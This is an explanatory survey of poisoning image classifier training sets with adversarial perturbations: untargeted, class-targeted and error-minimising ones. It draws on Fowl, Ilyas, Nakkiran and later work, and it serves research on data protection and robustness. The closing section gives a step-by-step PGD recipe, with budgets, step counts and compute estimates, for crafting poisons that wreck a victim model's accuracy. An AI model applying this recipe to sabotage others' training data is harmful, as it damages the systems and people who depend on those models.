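# Poisoning image training sets with adversarial examples: untargeted, class-targeted and hypocritical perturbations

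## What it means to poison a whole training set

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Its developers collect pictures with correct labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. Anyone who can alter the pictures beforehand can therefore alter the classifier, which researchers call data poisoning.

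Most poisoning attacks have a narrow aim. A backdoor attack plants a pattern that later triggers wrong answers, and another common kind tries to make a model misclassify one chosen image. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these from availability attacks, which lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images across the board. Availability attacks on deep networks had little success for years. Then *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial examples as poisons. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a trained classifier gets it wrong. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues replaced every image in a training set with its adversarial example, kept the correct labels, and trained new classifiers on the result. Some of those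 classifiers did worse than random guessing on ordinary photographs.

### The poisoner and the victim

The poisoner can change the pixels of the images that the victim will train on. In the set-up of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner does not know which network architecture, initialization method or training routine the victim will use. The victim trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and their labels. The poison's strength is measured by the network's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and a lower accuracy means a stronger poison.

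The attacker may alter every image in the training set but changes no labels. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog", so a person checking the set by eye would find nothing to correct. By contrast, early availability attacks, which worked best on simple models, often altered only a small portion of the data.

Most of the experiments use two public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

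It matters a good deal that the attacker can change every training image. Fowl and colleagues also tested a mixture in which a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean. A network trained on the clean tenth alone reached 82.30% accuracy, and one trained on the whole mixture reached 85.34%, so the poisoned images helped very little but did not lower accuracy. A victim with a separate supply of clean images still benefits from them, and the dramatic results below apply to victims who have none.

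A poison's effect can also depend on what the poisoner knows about the victim. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on a different poisoning method, tested its poison on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. The victim reached 36.83% accuracy under the paper's own training procedure and 55.34% under independent training code with the same architecture.

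### Data owners as poisoners

In most of this literature, the poisoner is the owner of the data. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of an organisation that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. Fowl and colleagues' paper on proprietary data considers social media companies, which display their users' photographs publicly and also train their own models on them. These companies would like the photographs to be useless to a competitor who scrapes them. The paper's example of an unwelcome scraper is Clearview AI, which built facial recognition for mass surveillance from pictures on social media.

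*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to private individuals, who want a selfie to work as a profile picture but be useless for training. These data owners have much less power than a platform, because they control only some of the images, cannot see the rest of the training set or interfere with training, and cannot revise a picture after uploading it. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses poisoning to license data. In its scheme, a company publishes perturbed dash-cam images for driving research, and a laboratory that registers and accepts the terms receives a secret key to remove the perturbation. Everybody else has the same files but cannot train a good model on them.

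It is unclear whether these perturbations would protect anyone in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey their protective uses in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, calling the data owner the "protector" and the unwanted trainer the "adversary". They find that researchers have tested most protections only against adversaries who adapt weakly or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. The protector also has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture. The adversary can then compress or filter the picture, or change the training method, and the protector cannot respond.

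### The objective, and why it resists a direct solution

Let $x_i$ be a training image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ the change that the poisoner adds to it. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the training set and $\mathcal{D}$ for the population of ordinary images from which it came. $F(x;\theta)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The poisoner's problem is then

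$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\ \text{minimising}\ \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)\ \text{over}\ \theta,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The second line is the victim, who trains in the normal way and finds parameters that make the loss on the altered images small. The first line is the poisoner, who picks the alterations so that those same parameters give a large loss on clean images. Feng and colleagues had posed essentially this problem in 2019, with a noise-generating network in place of a separate $\delta_i$ for each image.

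The usual way to approach such a maximisation is to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would most increase the objective, then take a small step that way and repeat. But a training pixel affects the loss on clean images only through the entire course of training. For every step, the poisoner would have to train a network to the end, record the whole run and differentiate back through it. For simple models such as support vector machines, one can often calculate the effect of a changed training point exactly. For deep networks, Fowl's group calls the direct approach intractable in both of its 2021 papers.

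An earlier attempt, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González et al., 2017), computed the gradient while running the learning procedure in reverse, which saves a lot of computation. Fowl's group reports that Muñoz-González and colleagues themselves described the method as ineffective against deep networks.

"Intractable" now needs some qualification. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) confirms that naive differentiation through training would take terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Its algorithm stores a few snapshots of training and re-runs short stretches to rebuild the rest, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With ordinary training routines, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless, so the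 researchers had to modify the routine, for instance by widening the network and scaling down its outputs. Their attack then cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack of the same type had only lowered it to 91%. The attacker was allowed to corrupt only a small fraction of the training set, so the 78% doesn't measure how much damage poisoning the whole set can do.

### The budget of 8/255 and projected gradient descent

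A digital photograph stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ normally contains every change that moves no value by more than 8. This budget is written $\epsilon = 8/255$ because networks usually receive the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It limits how far each value can move (an $\ell_\infty$ bound) but not how many can move, so the poisoner may shift every value in the picture.

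Huang and colleagues treat changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible, based on earlier work on adversarial examples. This convention is perhaps generous, since Fowl and colleagues describe even 4/255 as "almost imperceptible" and suggest a smaller budget where image quality matters. The damage depends on which changes the poisoner chooses, because changes of this size do little harm in themselves. Random noise at 8/255 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 90.52%.

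The standard way to choose them is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack on trained networks. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes how the network's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, then moves every value by a fixed small amount in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has strayed outside the budget, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge. Then it repeats. In symbols,

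$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F(x^{t};\theta),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Seven such steps in one direction would cover 14 levels, so the pulling back does real work. They also restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. That is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that an attacker relying on gradients can do to a given image.

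PGD is computationally feasible where the two-level problem is not, because the network's parameters stay fixed throughout. Fowl and colleagues ran 250 steps per image, none of which required a new training run.

Mądry's group also intended PGD for defence. In adversarial training, the developer computes new adversarial examples against the current network at each step, so the network learns to withstand small changes. A poisoned training set instead contains one fixed altered copy of each image, computed in advance against another network, and the victim trains on that copy.

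### Raising the loss or lowering it

With PGD in hand, Fowl and colleagues give up on the two-level problem and solve an easier one. They train a network on clean data, freeze its parameters at $\theta^*$, and look for perturbations that raise its loss on every training image:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i).$$

The frozen network is the surrogate, and the altered images form an adversarial poison. The formula no longer includes the victim network or the clean test images, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on the altered images will do badly. Only experiments could show whether it does. Some months earlier, Huang and colleagues had run a similar test with a weaker attack and concluded that noise of this kind, computed separately for each image, could not stop a network from learning. Training the surrogate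 also requires a clean dataset, which a platform has but a private person usually lacks.

Huang's group did the opposite, changing each image so that the loss on its correct label falls close to zero. Training corrects a network's errors, so an image on which the network makes no error leaves little to correct. The algorithm is PGD with the sign reversed. Their error-minimizing noise is made by optimising the noise and the network in turn, whereas hypocritical perturbations lower the loss of a fixed, pretrained surrogate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues write the two approaches as the maximum and the minimum of the same quantity, the victim's loss on clean test data. Taken literally, the minimum would yield images that train a network unusually well, but Huang's method lowers the loss on the perturbed training images instead.

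Fowl's group also tried a version in which the poisoner decides where each class should go:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i)).$$

Here $g$ is a permutation of the labels that leaves no class in place. For example, the poisoner might push every dog towards "cat" and every cat towards "ship". This is a class-targeted poison. The target is a wrong class, and the poison is meant to reduce accuracy on all test images. In the wider literature, a "targeted" poisoning attack instead makes the victim misclassify a few test images picked in advance, while overall accuracy barely changes. Fowl and colleagues note, in the paper on proprietary data, that some of these attacks perturb up to 10% of the training set to get a single image misclassified. A class-targeted poison also gives each image its own perturbation, whereas a class-wise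 perturbation is the same pattern added to every image of a class.

### Accuracy below chance

Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Huang and colleagues aimed to reduce models to random guessing, which is the lowest accuracy to expect from a poison that works by destroying information.

Some poisons push accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. Feng and colleagues cut a network's accuracy on MNIST, which also has ten classes, from 99.32% to 0.25%, though with a far larger budget of 0.3 of the full range. Fowl and colleagues brought a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 down to 6.25%. Random guessing on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would typically miss 10% by about 0.3 of a percentage point, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the lower score.

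With ten classes, a network that had learned nothing about clean images would score about 10%. To do reliably worse, it must have learned something real about them and tied it to the wrong labels. With two classes, for example, a classifier that is wrong 95% of the time becomes 95% accurate when its two answers are swapped. The correction is less simple with ten classes, but the inference still holds. If the poisoned images were merely too damaged to learn from, or if training never got going, accuracy would be near 10%, so neither explains the 6.25%.

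The argument does not apply to ImageNet as it stands. The strongest poison that Fowl and colleagues tested there cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, which is too low for the classifier to be useful but still more than fourteen times chance.

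## The 2019 experiments with mislabelled adversarial images

Two years before Fowl and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples with correct labels, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on adversarial examples with wrong labels. Those networks did surprisingly well on ordinary photographs. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is about why tiny perturbations fool classifiers, not about poisoning. But renaming the labels in one of its two datasets turns that dataset into a class-targeted poison.

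### Features that a small change can reverse

Earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the very large number of pixels in an image or by accidents in the training sample. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that many perturbations alter patterns that actually predict the class. Developers usually train a classifier only to be accurate, so it will use any pattern that helps, including those people cannot see.

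They define these patterns for two classes, with labels $y=-1$ and $y=+1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

which means that $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after an adversary has made the most harmful permitted change to every image:

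$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 on cats and −0.2 on dogs, and a permitted change can move it by 0.5. The feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can bring its average on cats down to −0.3. A feature that averages ±0.9 and moves by at most 0.1 is robust. Standard training gives weight to both kinds of feature because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

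*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) adapts these definitions to more than two classes by defining each feature relative to one class, and applies them to medical scans.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that gives the same value on every image the data can contain but a very different value on nearby images. The second function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adding useless, fragile noise to a robust feature can also produce a useful non-robust feature. They base their argument on what networks learned in the experiments.

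### Two mislabelled datasets

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10. For each training image they picked a target class $t$, ran 100 steps of PGD to lower the network's loss on that class, and saved the altered image with the label $t$. They limited the $\ell_2$ norm of each perturbation, the square root of the summed squared changes, to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.3 levels out of 255 per value. These perturbations were small even by the standards of the poisoning literature, since an image that uses the whole 8/255 budget has an $\ell_2$ change of about 1.74.

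In the first dataset, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$, the target is a random class, so the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting its label. In the second, $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, the target is always the next class in the list. The CIFAR-10 classes are, in order, airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, so every dog is labelled "frog" and every truck "airplane". The visible content predicts these labels perfectly, but a network that learned this false rule would classify every clean dog as a frog and score close to zero on the ordinary test set.

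They trained new networks on both datasets and tested them on ordinary images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Test images | Trained on original images and labels | Trained on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ | Trained on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
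| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those on restricted ImageNet, because chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. In restricted ImageNet, "dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes, so a classifier that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if the test images keep those proportions. Neither perturbed training set favours the label "dog", so the networks are unlikely to have learned to do this. The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes. The networks scored 55% after training on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ and 44% after training on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$.

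The 43.7% is the more informative result, because the visible content of $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ could only have misled the network. Whatever the network learned about real frogs came from the perturbations on pictures of dogs, so those perturbations must contain patterns that a new network can find and that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

The same group explained this reasoning in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on the paper in the online journal *Distill*. The reply contrasts two possible worlds. In World 1, the attacked classifier relies heavily on something unrelated to the class of a natural image, and the perturbation exploits this quirk. A new network trained on such perturbations would learn the quirk and fail on natural images. In World 2, the perturbation changes something that is related to the class,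 so the new network can use it. The group points out that networks trained on the two datasets would not have generalised in World 1. The result is also evidence against the idea that the features are mixtures of robust features and useless noise. If they were, PGD would have changed only the noise, the robust part would still have matched the original class, and the network would have learned the false rule.

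Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the network followed the false rule. They shifted every test label by one class, so that a dog counted as a "frog", and the network trained on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ scored 16.2%. The remaining 40% or so of its answers fitted neither rule. Then they rebuilt the dataset with an adversarially trained network as the surrogate. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so attacking it should add few of them to the images. A classifier trained on the rebuilt $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Because the perturbations gave it little to learn from, it learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

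The commenter Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one through the labels, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that networks of other architectures also learned from the data, so the new network could not have been copying parameters. It may well have copied features, but that is what Engstrom and colleagues hypothesized, and copied features help on natural images only if they were already useful there. They acknowledge that some architectures might be unable to learn these features.

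### Leakage of robust features

The random dataset has a weakness that the deterministic one does not have. Goh (2019) asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether PGD might also strengthen robust features slightly, but enough for a network to learn from them.

Engstrom and colleagues explain in their reply how this could happen. Take a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a permitted perturbation can move by 0.1. Under random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label, because half the cats are now labelled "dog". PGD then raises the feature by 0.1 on every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image labelled "dog", so its average becomes +0.1 for the label "cat" and −0.1 for the label "dog". A model that learns this weak correlation will associate high values with "cat" and classify clean images perfectly without using any non-robust feature.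 With deterministic labels, every cat is labelled "dog" and still has a value of 0.9, so the same model would learn the rule backwards.

Goh measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ten linear features from a robust linear classifier. Because the features are linear, he could verify by calculation that they were robust to $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.25. For each mislabelled dataset, he trained a linear classifier on those ten features alone and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% with $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ and 6.81% with $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$.

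The 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage, since features from a robust deep network might have recovered more. Goh compares it with an accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leakage is proportionally larger than his comparison suggests. A control by Ilyas and colleagues also fits his explanation. When they built $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ with the adversarially trained surrogate, new networks still reached 25.2%.

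Goh found no leakage for $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$. His 6.81% accuracy is below chance, as one would expect if robust features point to the wrong class, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern about $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ was valid and said it was one of their main reasons for building $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$.

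### From mislabelled images to a poison

Nakkiran's comment, which *Distill* published on 6 August 2019, ends with a short addendum on data poisoning. Write $X^{Y\to Y+1}$ for an image $X$ of class $Y$ that PGD has pushed towards the next class. The $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ experiment shows that a network trained on the pairs

$$(X^{Y\to Y+1},\;Y+1)$$

learns to answer $Y$ on a clean image $X$ much more often than chance. Now subtract one from every label in the training set and leave the images alone. Class names mean nothing to the training procedure, which only has to sort images into ten numbered slots. The network therefore learns exactly as before, except that each of its answers also moves down by one. Trained on the pairs

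$$(X^{Y\to Y+1},\;Y),$$

it learns to answer $Y-1$ on a clean image $X$. But $Y$ is the correct label of $X$, so the new training set is a class-targeted poison.

In $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, for example, a picture of a deer has a perturbation that contains dog patterns, and its label is "dog". The network learns to connect dog patterns with "dog" and recognises many real dogs. After the renaming, the same picture has its correct label, "deer", so the network learns to connect dog patterns with "deer" and often classifies clean photographs of dogs as "deer".

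Nakkiran concluded that an attacker who can change every training image imperceptibly could destroy a classifier's accuracy. He expected the attacker could also choose which classes the victim would confuse, for example by swapping cats and dogs. He inferred from the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported that an attacker with the same perturbation budget could make a CIFAR-10 network give the shifted answer that often.

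The renaming also swaps the roles of the two kinds of feature. Visible content misleads a network trained on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ but helps one trained on the poison, and the perturbations have the opposite effects. The poisoned network's clean accuracy must therefore equal the accuracy of the $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ network on shifted labels. This is 16.2% for Ilyas and colleagues' data, though Nakkiran did not point out this figure.

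The argument assumes that training treats all labels alike, as it does with the usual loss and random initialisation. It also requires a fixed permutation of the labels, so it does not apply to $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$, where images of one class have many different labels and no renaming would make them all correct.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), who cite both Ilyas and Nakkiran, trained networks on such a poison in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. One of their attacks uses 100 steps of PGD to push the images of each class towards a fixed wrong class. At a budget of 8/255, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.62% to 15.70%. This is close to the 16.2% that the symmetry predicts for Ilyas and colleagues' images, though partly by luck, because the budget and the victim's architecture differ. Fowl and colleagues, who cite Ilyas but not Nakkiran, reached 7.25% with a class-targeted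 poison at 8/255. They also reversed the renaming by giving an actual poison the labels that the surrogate assigned to it, which raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The main part of Nakkiran's comment argues that some adversarial examples are "bugs", meaning flaws of one particular classifier that have nothing to do with the data. To make them, he changed the attack. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient probably includes some real features of the class. If it pushes a dog towards "airplane", for instance, it may make the picture bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting points and had the attack minimise

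$$\mathcal{L}(f,x,y_{targ})+\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathcal{L}(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ to predict the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class $y$. A change that adds real airplane features would move all eleven networks towards predicting airplane, so the second term penalises it.

The attack still fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time within 8/255. Nakkiran then trained a new ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack, and the perturbations pushed it to the target class only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled $f$ 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time. When he rebuilt $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$ with the non-transferring images, the networks he trained on it scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. They had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels and had apparently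 learned nothing from the perturbations. The second term may also have made the images look more typical of their true class to a network, which would strengthen the false rule, so the 75.9% may slightly overstate how little the networks learned from the perturbations.

By the symmetry, each score on the shifted labels is also the clean accuracy of a network trained on the same images with correct labels. Every entry in the last column of the table is inferred, because neither Nakkiran nor Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on the poisoned version. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

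| Perturbations | Budget | Accuracy on true labels after training on relabelled images | Accuracy on shifted labels, and so the implied clean accuracy of a poisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD, 100 steps | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD, 100 steps, robust surrogate | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, 10 steps | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
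| Nakkiran, non-transferring | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, 10 steps | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

If the inference is right, how often an attack fools the surrogate is a poor guide to how strong a poison it makes. Nakkiran's two $\ell_\infty$ attacks fooled the surrogate almost equally often, but the implied accuracy of the poisoned network is about 40% for one and 76% for the other. It would also mean that ordinary PGD can make a fairly weak poison at the full 8/255. The implied 40% is far above the 15.70% that Tao and colleagues measured with 100 steps and the 7.25% that Fowl and colleagues measured with 250. The number of steps may explain much of the gap, but the three experiments also differed in other ways, such as the image augmentation that Fowl's group used while crafting the poisons.

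Nakkiran gave a second example, in which the data has no fragile features. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it had memorised nearly all of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here the vulnerability came from overfitting to wrong labels.

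Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs in a model would not remove adversarial examples, because some of them rely on features that generalise. They also took the failure to transfer as support for their view. In the original paper, they had trained five architectures on $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$, and the architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the surrogate's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's dataset fit this trend, because its adversarial examples did not transfer and models learned nothing useful from it.

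Their answer to another of Nakkiran's points is weaker. He had suggested that PGD might merely leak some features of the target class along with the bugs. They replied that a small leak would leave a network relying mainly on the visible content, whereas theirs relied more on the perturbations, by 43.7% to 16.2%. That holds for their own dataset, but in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ version with ordinary PGD, the network relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%, and in his $\ell_2$ version the two were nearly even. How much a new network learns from PGD perturbations seems to depend on how one runs PGD.

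### The dispute in 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and try to count them. They reran the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% for $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{rand}$ and 33.4% for $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_{det}$. The main finding held up, though the second figure was ten percentage points lower than the original. When they used Nakkiran's non-transferring attack, the accuracies fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

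To count what they call adversarial bugs, examples that fool only the attacked network, they trained four more copies of that network from different random starting points. They took the difference between the copies' average outputs on the original and perturbed images, and divided it by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies respond to the perturbed image much as they would to a member of another class. If the value is near 0, only the attacked network was fooled, and the example counts as a bug.

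With a standard ResNet-50 and 100 steps of PGD, the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1 fell from 64.3% at a budget of 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs take less perturbation to create, and PGD uses features of the data once the budget is large enough. If this holds for poisons, the perturbations in an adversarial poison at the usual 8/255 consist largely of patterns that a victim model can learn from. But the 0.2% does not mean that nearly all the examples transfer, because the cutoff is lenient. An image counts as using features even if it moves the copies only a fifth of the way towards another class.

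The researchers also found that bugs are fragile. They took adversarial examples made with a 16/255 budget and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used to train the network. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time, but non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to their true class 85.7% of the time. Many victims use such augmentation in training, so it would probably weaken any poison that relied on bugs.

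Another finding supports the view that the two weaknesses are distinct. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to change the data features was about 0.013 of the pixel range, the same as for standard training, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

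Using transfer to define bugs is somewhat circular, since bugs then fail to transfer by definition. The retraining and augmentation results are better evidence, because either could have come out differently. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum, and that their measure may fail when training runs of the same architecture give very different networks.

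Crawford and colleagues' work also bears on Nakkiran's complaint that the definition of a non-robust feature depends on the classifier. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues had built a third dataset, meant to contain only robust features, by altering images until an adversarially trained network represented them the same way as chosen training images. A network given ordinary training on that dataset kept 48.2% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for one trained on the original images. Crawford and colleagues repeated this with $\ell_\infty$ attacks and found that the network's accuracy fell to 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks used features that the other copies of the network shared, so the network had apparently found non-robust features in a dataset meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude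 that a dataset's features depend on how a network processes the images as well as on the images themselves.

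## Poisoning CIFAR-10 with untargeted adversarial examples

In the 2019 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps and Nakkiran ran it for 10, and both gave the altered images wrong labels. Fowl and colleagues ran it for 250 steps and kept the correct labels, so they could measure the damage to a victim directly instead of inferring it. Their basic attack is untargeted, so it pushes each image towards whatever wrong class raises the surrogate's loss. The surrogate may classify one dog as a cat and the next as a horse.

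### The recipe

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the clean CIFAR-10 training set for 40 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the whole set.
2. Freeze the network at $\theta^*$ and use it as the surrogate.
3. For each training image $x_i$, start from a random perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget of 8/255.
4. Apply a random augmentation, such as a small shift or a flip, to the perturbed image. Compute the surrogate's loss on the correct label $y_i$, and the effect of each value in $\delta_i$ on that loss.
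5. Take one PGD step on $\delta_i$ in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the image has had 250 updates, then save $x_i+\delta_i$ with its original label.

If $A_t$ is the augmentation drawn at step $t$, one update is

$$\delta_i^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta_i^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(A_t(x_i+\delta_i^{t});\theta^*),y_i\big)\Big).$$

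The attack uses augmentation because victims usually shift and flip their training images at random, and a perturbation that only works at one exact position might lose its effect. The augmentation has to be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through the shift or flip to the original pixels. Fowl's group borrowed the idea from work on targeted poisoning. The surrogate has already trained on these images and fits them well, so its loss on them starts near zero and the gradient is tiny. Taking only the gradient's sign discards its size, so the attack can take full-size steps from the start.

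Without the augmentation, these steps carry out the one-level maximisation given earlier, for one image at a time. The one-level problem drops the lower level of the two-level problem because the surrogate's parameters are constants, while the victim's would depend on the perturbations. In the two-level problem, the goal is a high loss on clean images for a network trained on poisoned ones, while in the recipe it is a high loss on poisoned images for a network trained on clean ones. Researchers had some reason to doubt that solving one would solve the other. In his doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, Fowl (2022) recalls that loss maximisation was thought to be a poor way to build availability poisons, and cites Huang and colleagues.

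### What the poison costs to make

Perturbing 50,000 images for 250 steps takes 12.5 million single-image forward-backward passes. Training the surrogate for 40 epochs takes 2 million, so crafting the perturbations takes about six times as much computation. If the poisoner instead retrained a network before each of the 250 steps, as the two-level problem requires, the retraining alone would take 500 million passes. Differentiating through each training run would take still more computation and create the storage problem described earlier.

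The released code, *adversarial poisons*, comes with an estimate that poisoning CIFAR-10 takes several hours, depending on the graphics processor (GPU). By default, it repeats the search for perturbations from more than one random starting point. Using a single start saves time but may weaken the poison.

Since the surrogate never changes, the best perturbation for one image does not depend on any other image. The poisoner can therefore perturb the images one at a time, in any order or on separate machines. The ImageNet version of the code relies on this to split the dataset into 52 parts of 25,000 images, each of which takes one to three days. Running every part at once on 52 machines could finish the job within three days, compared with the 52 to 156 days one machine would need.

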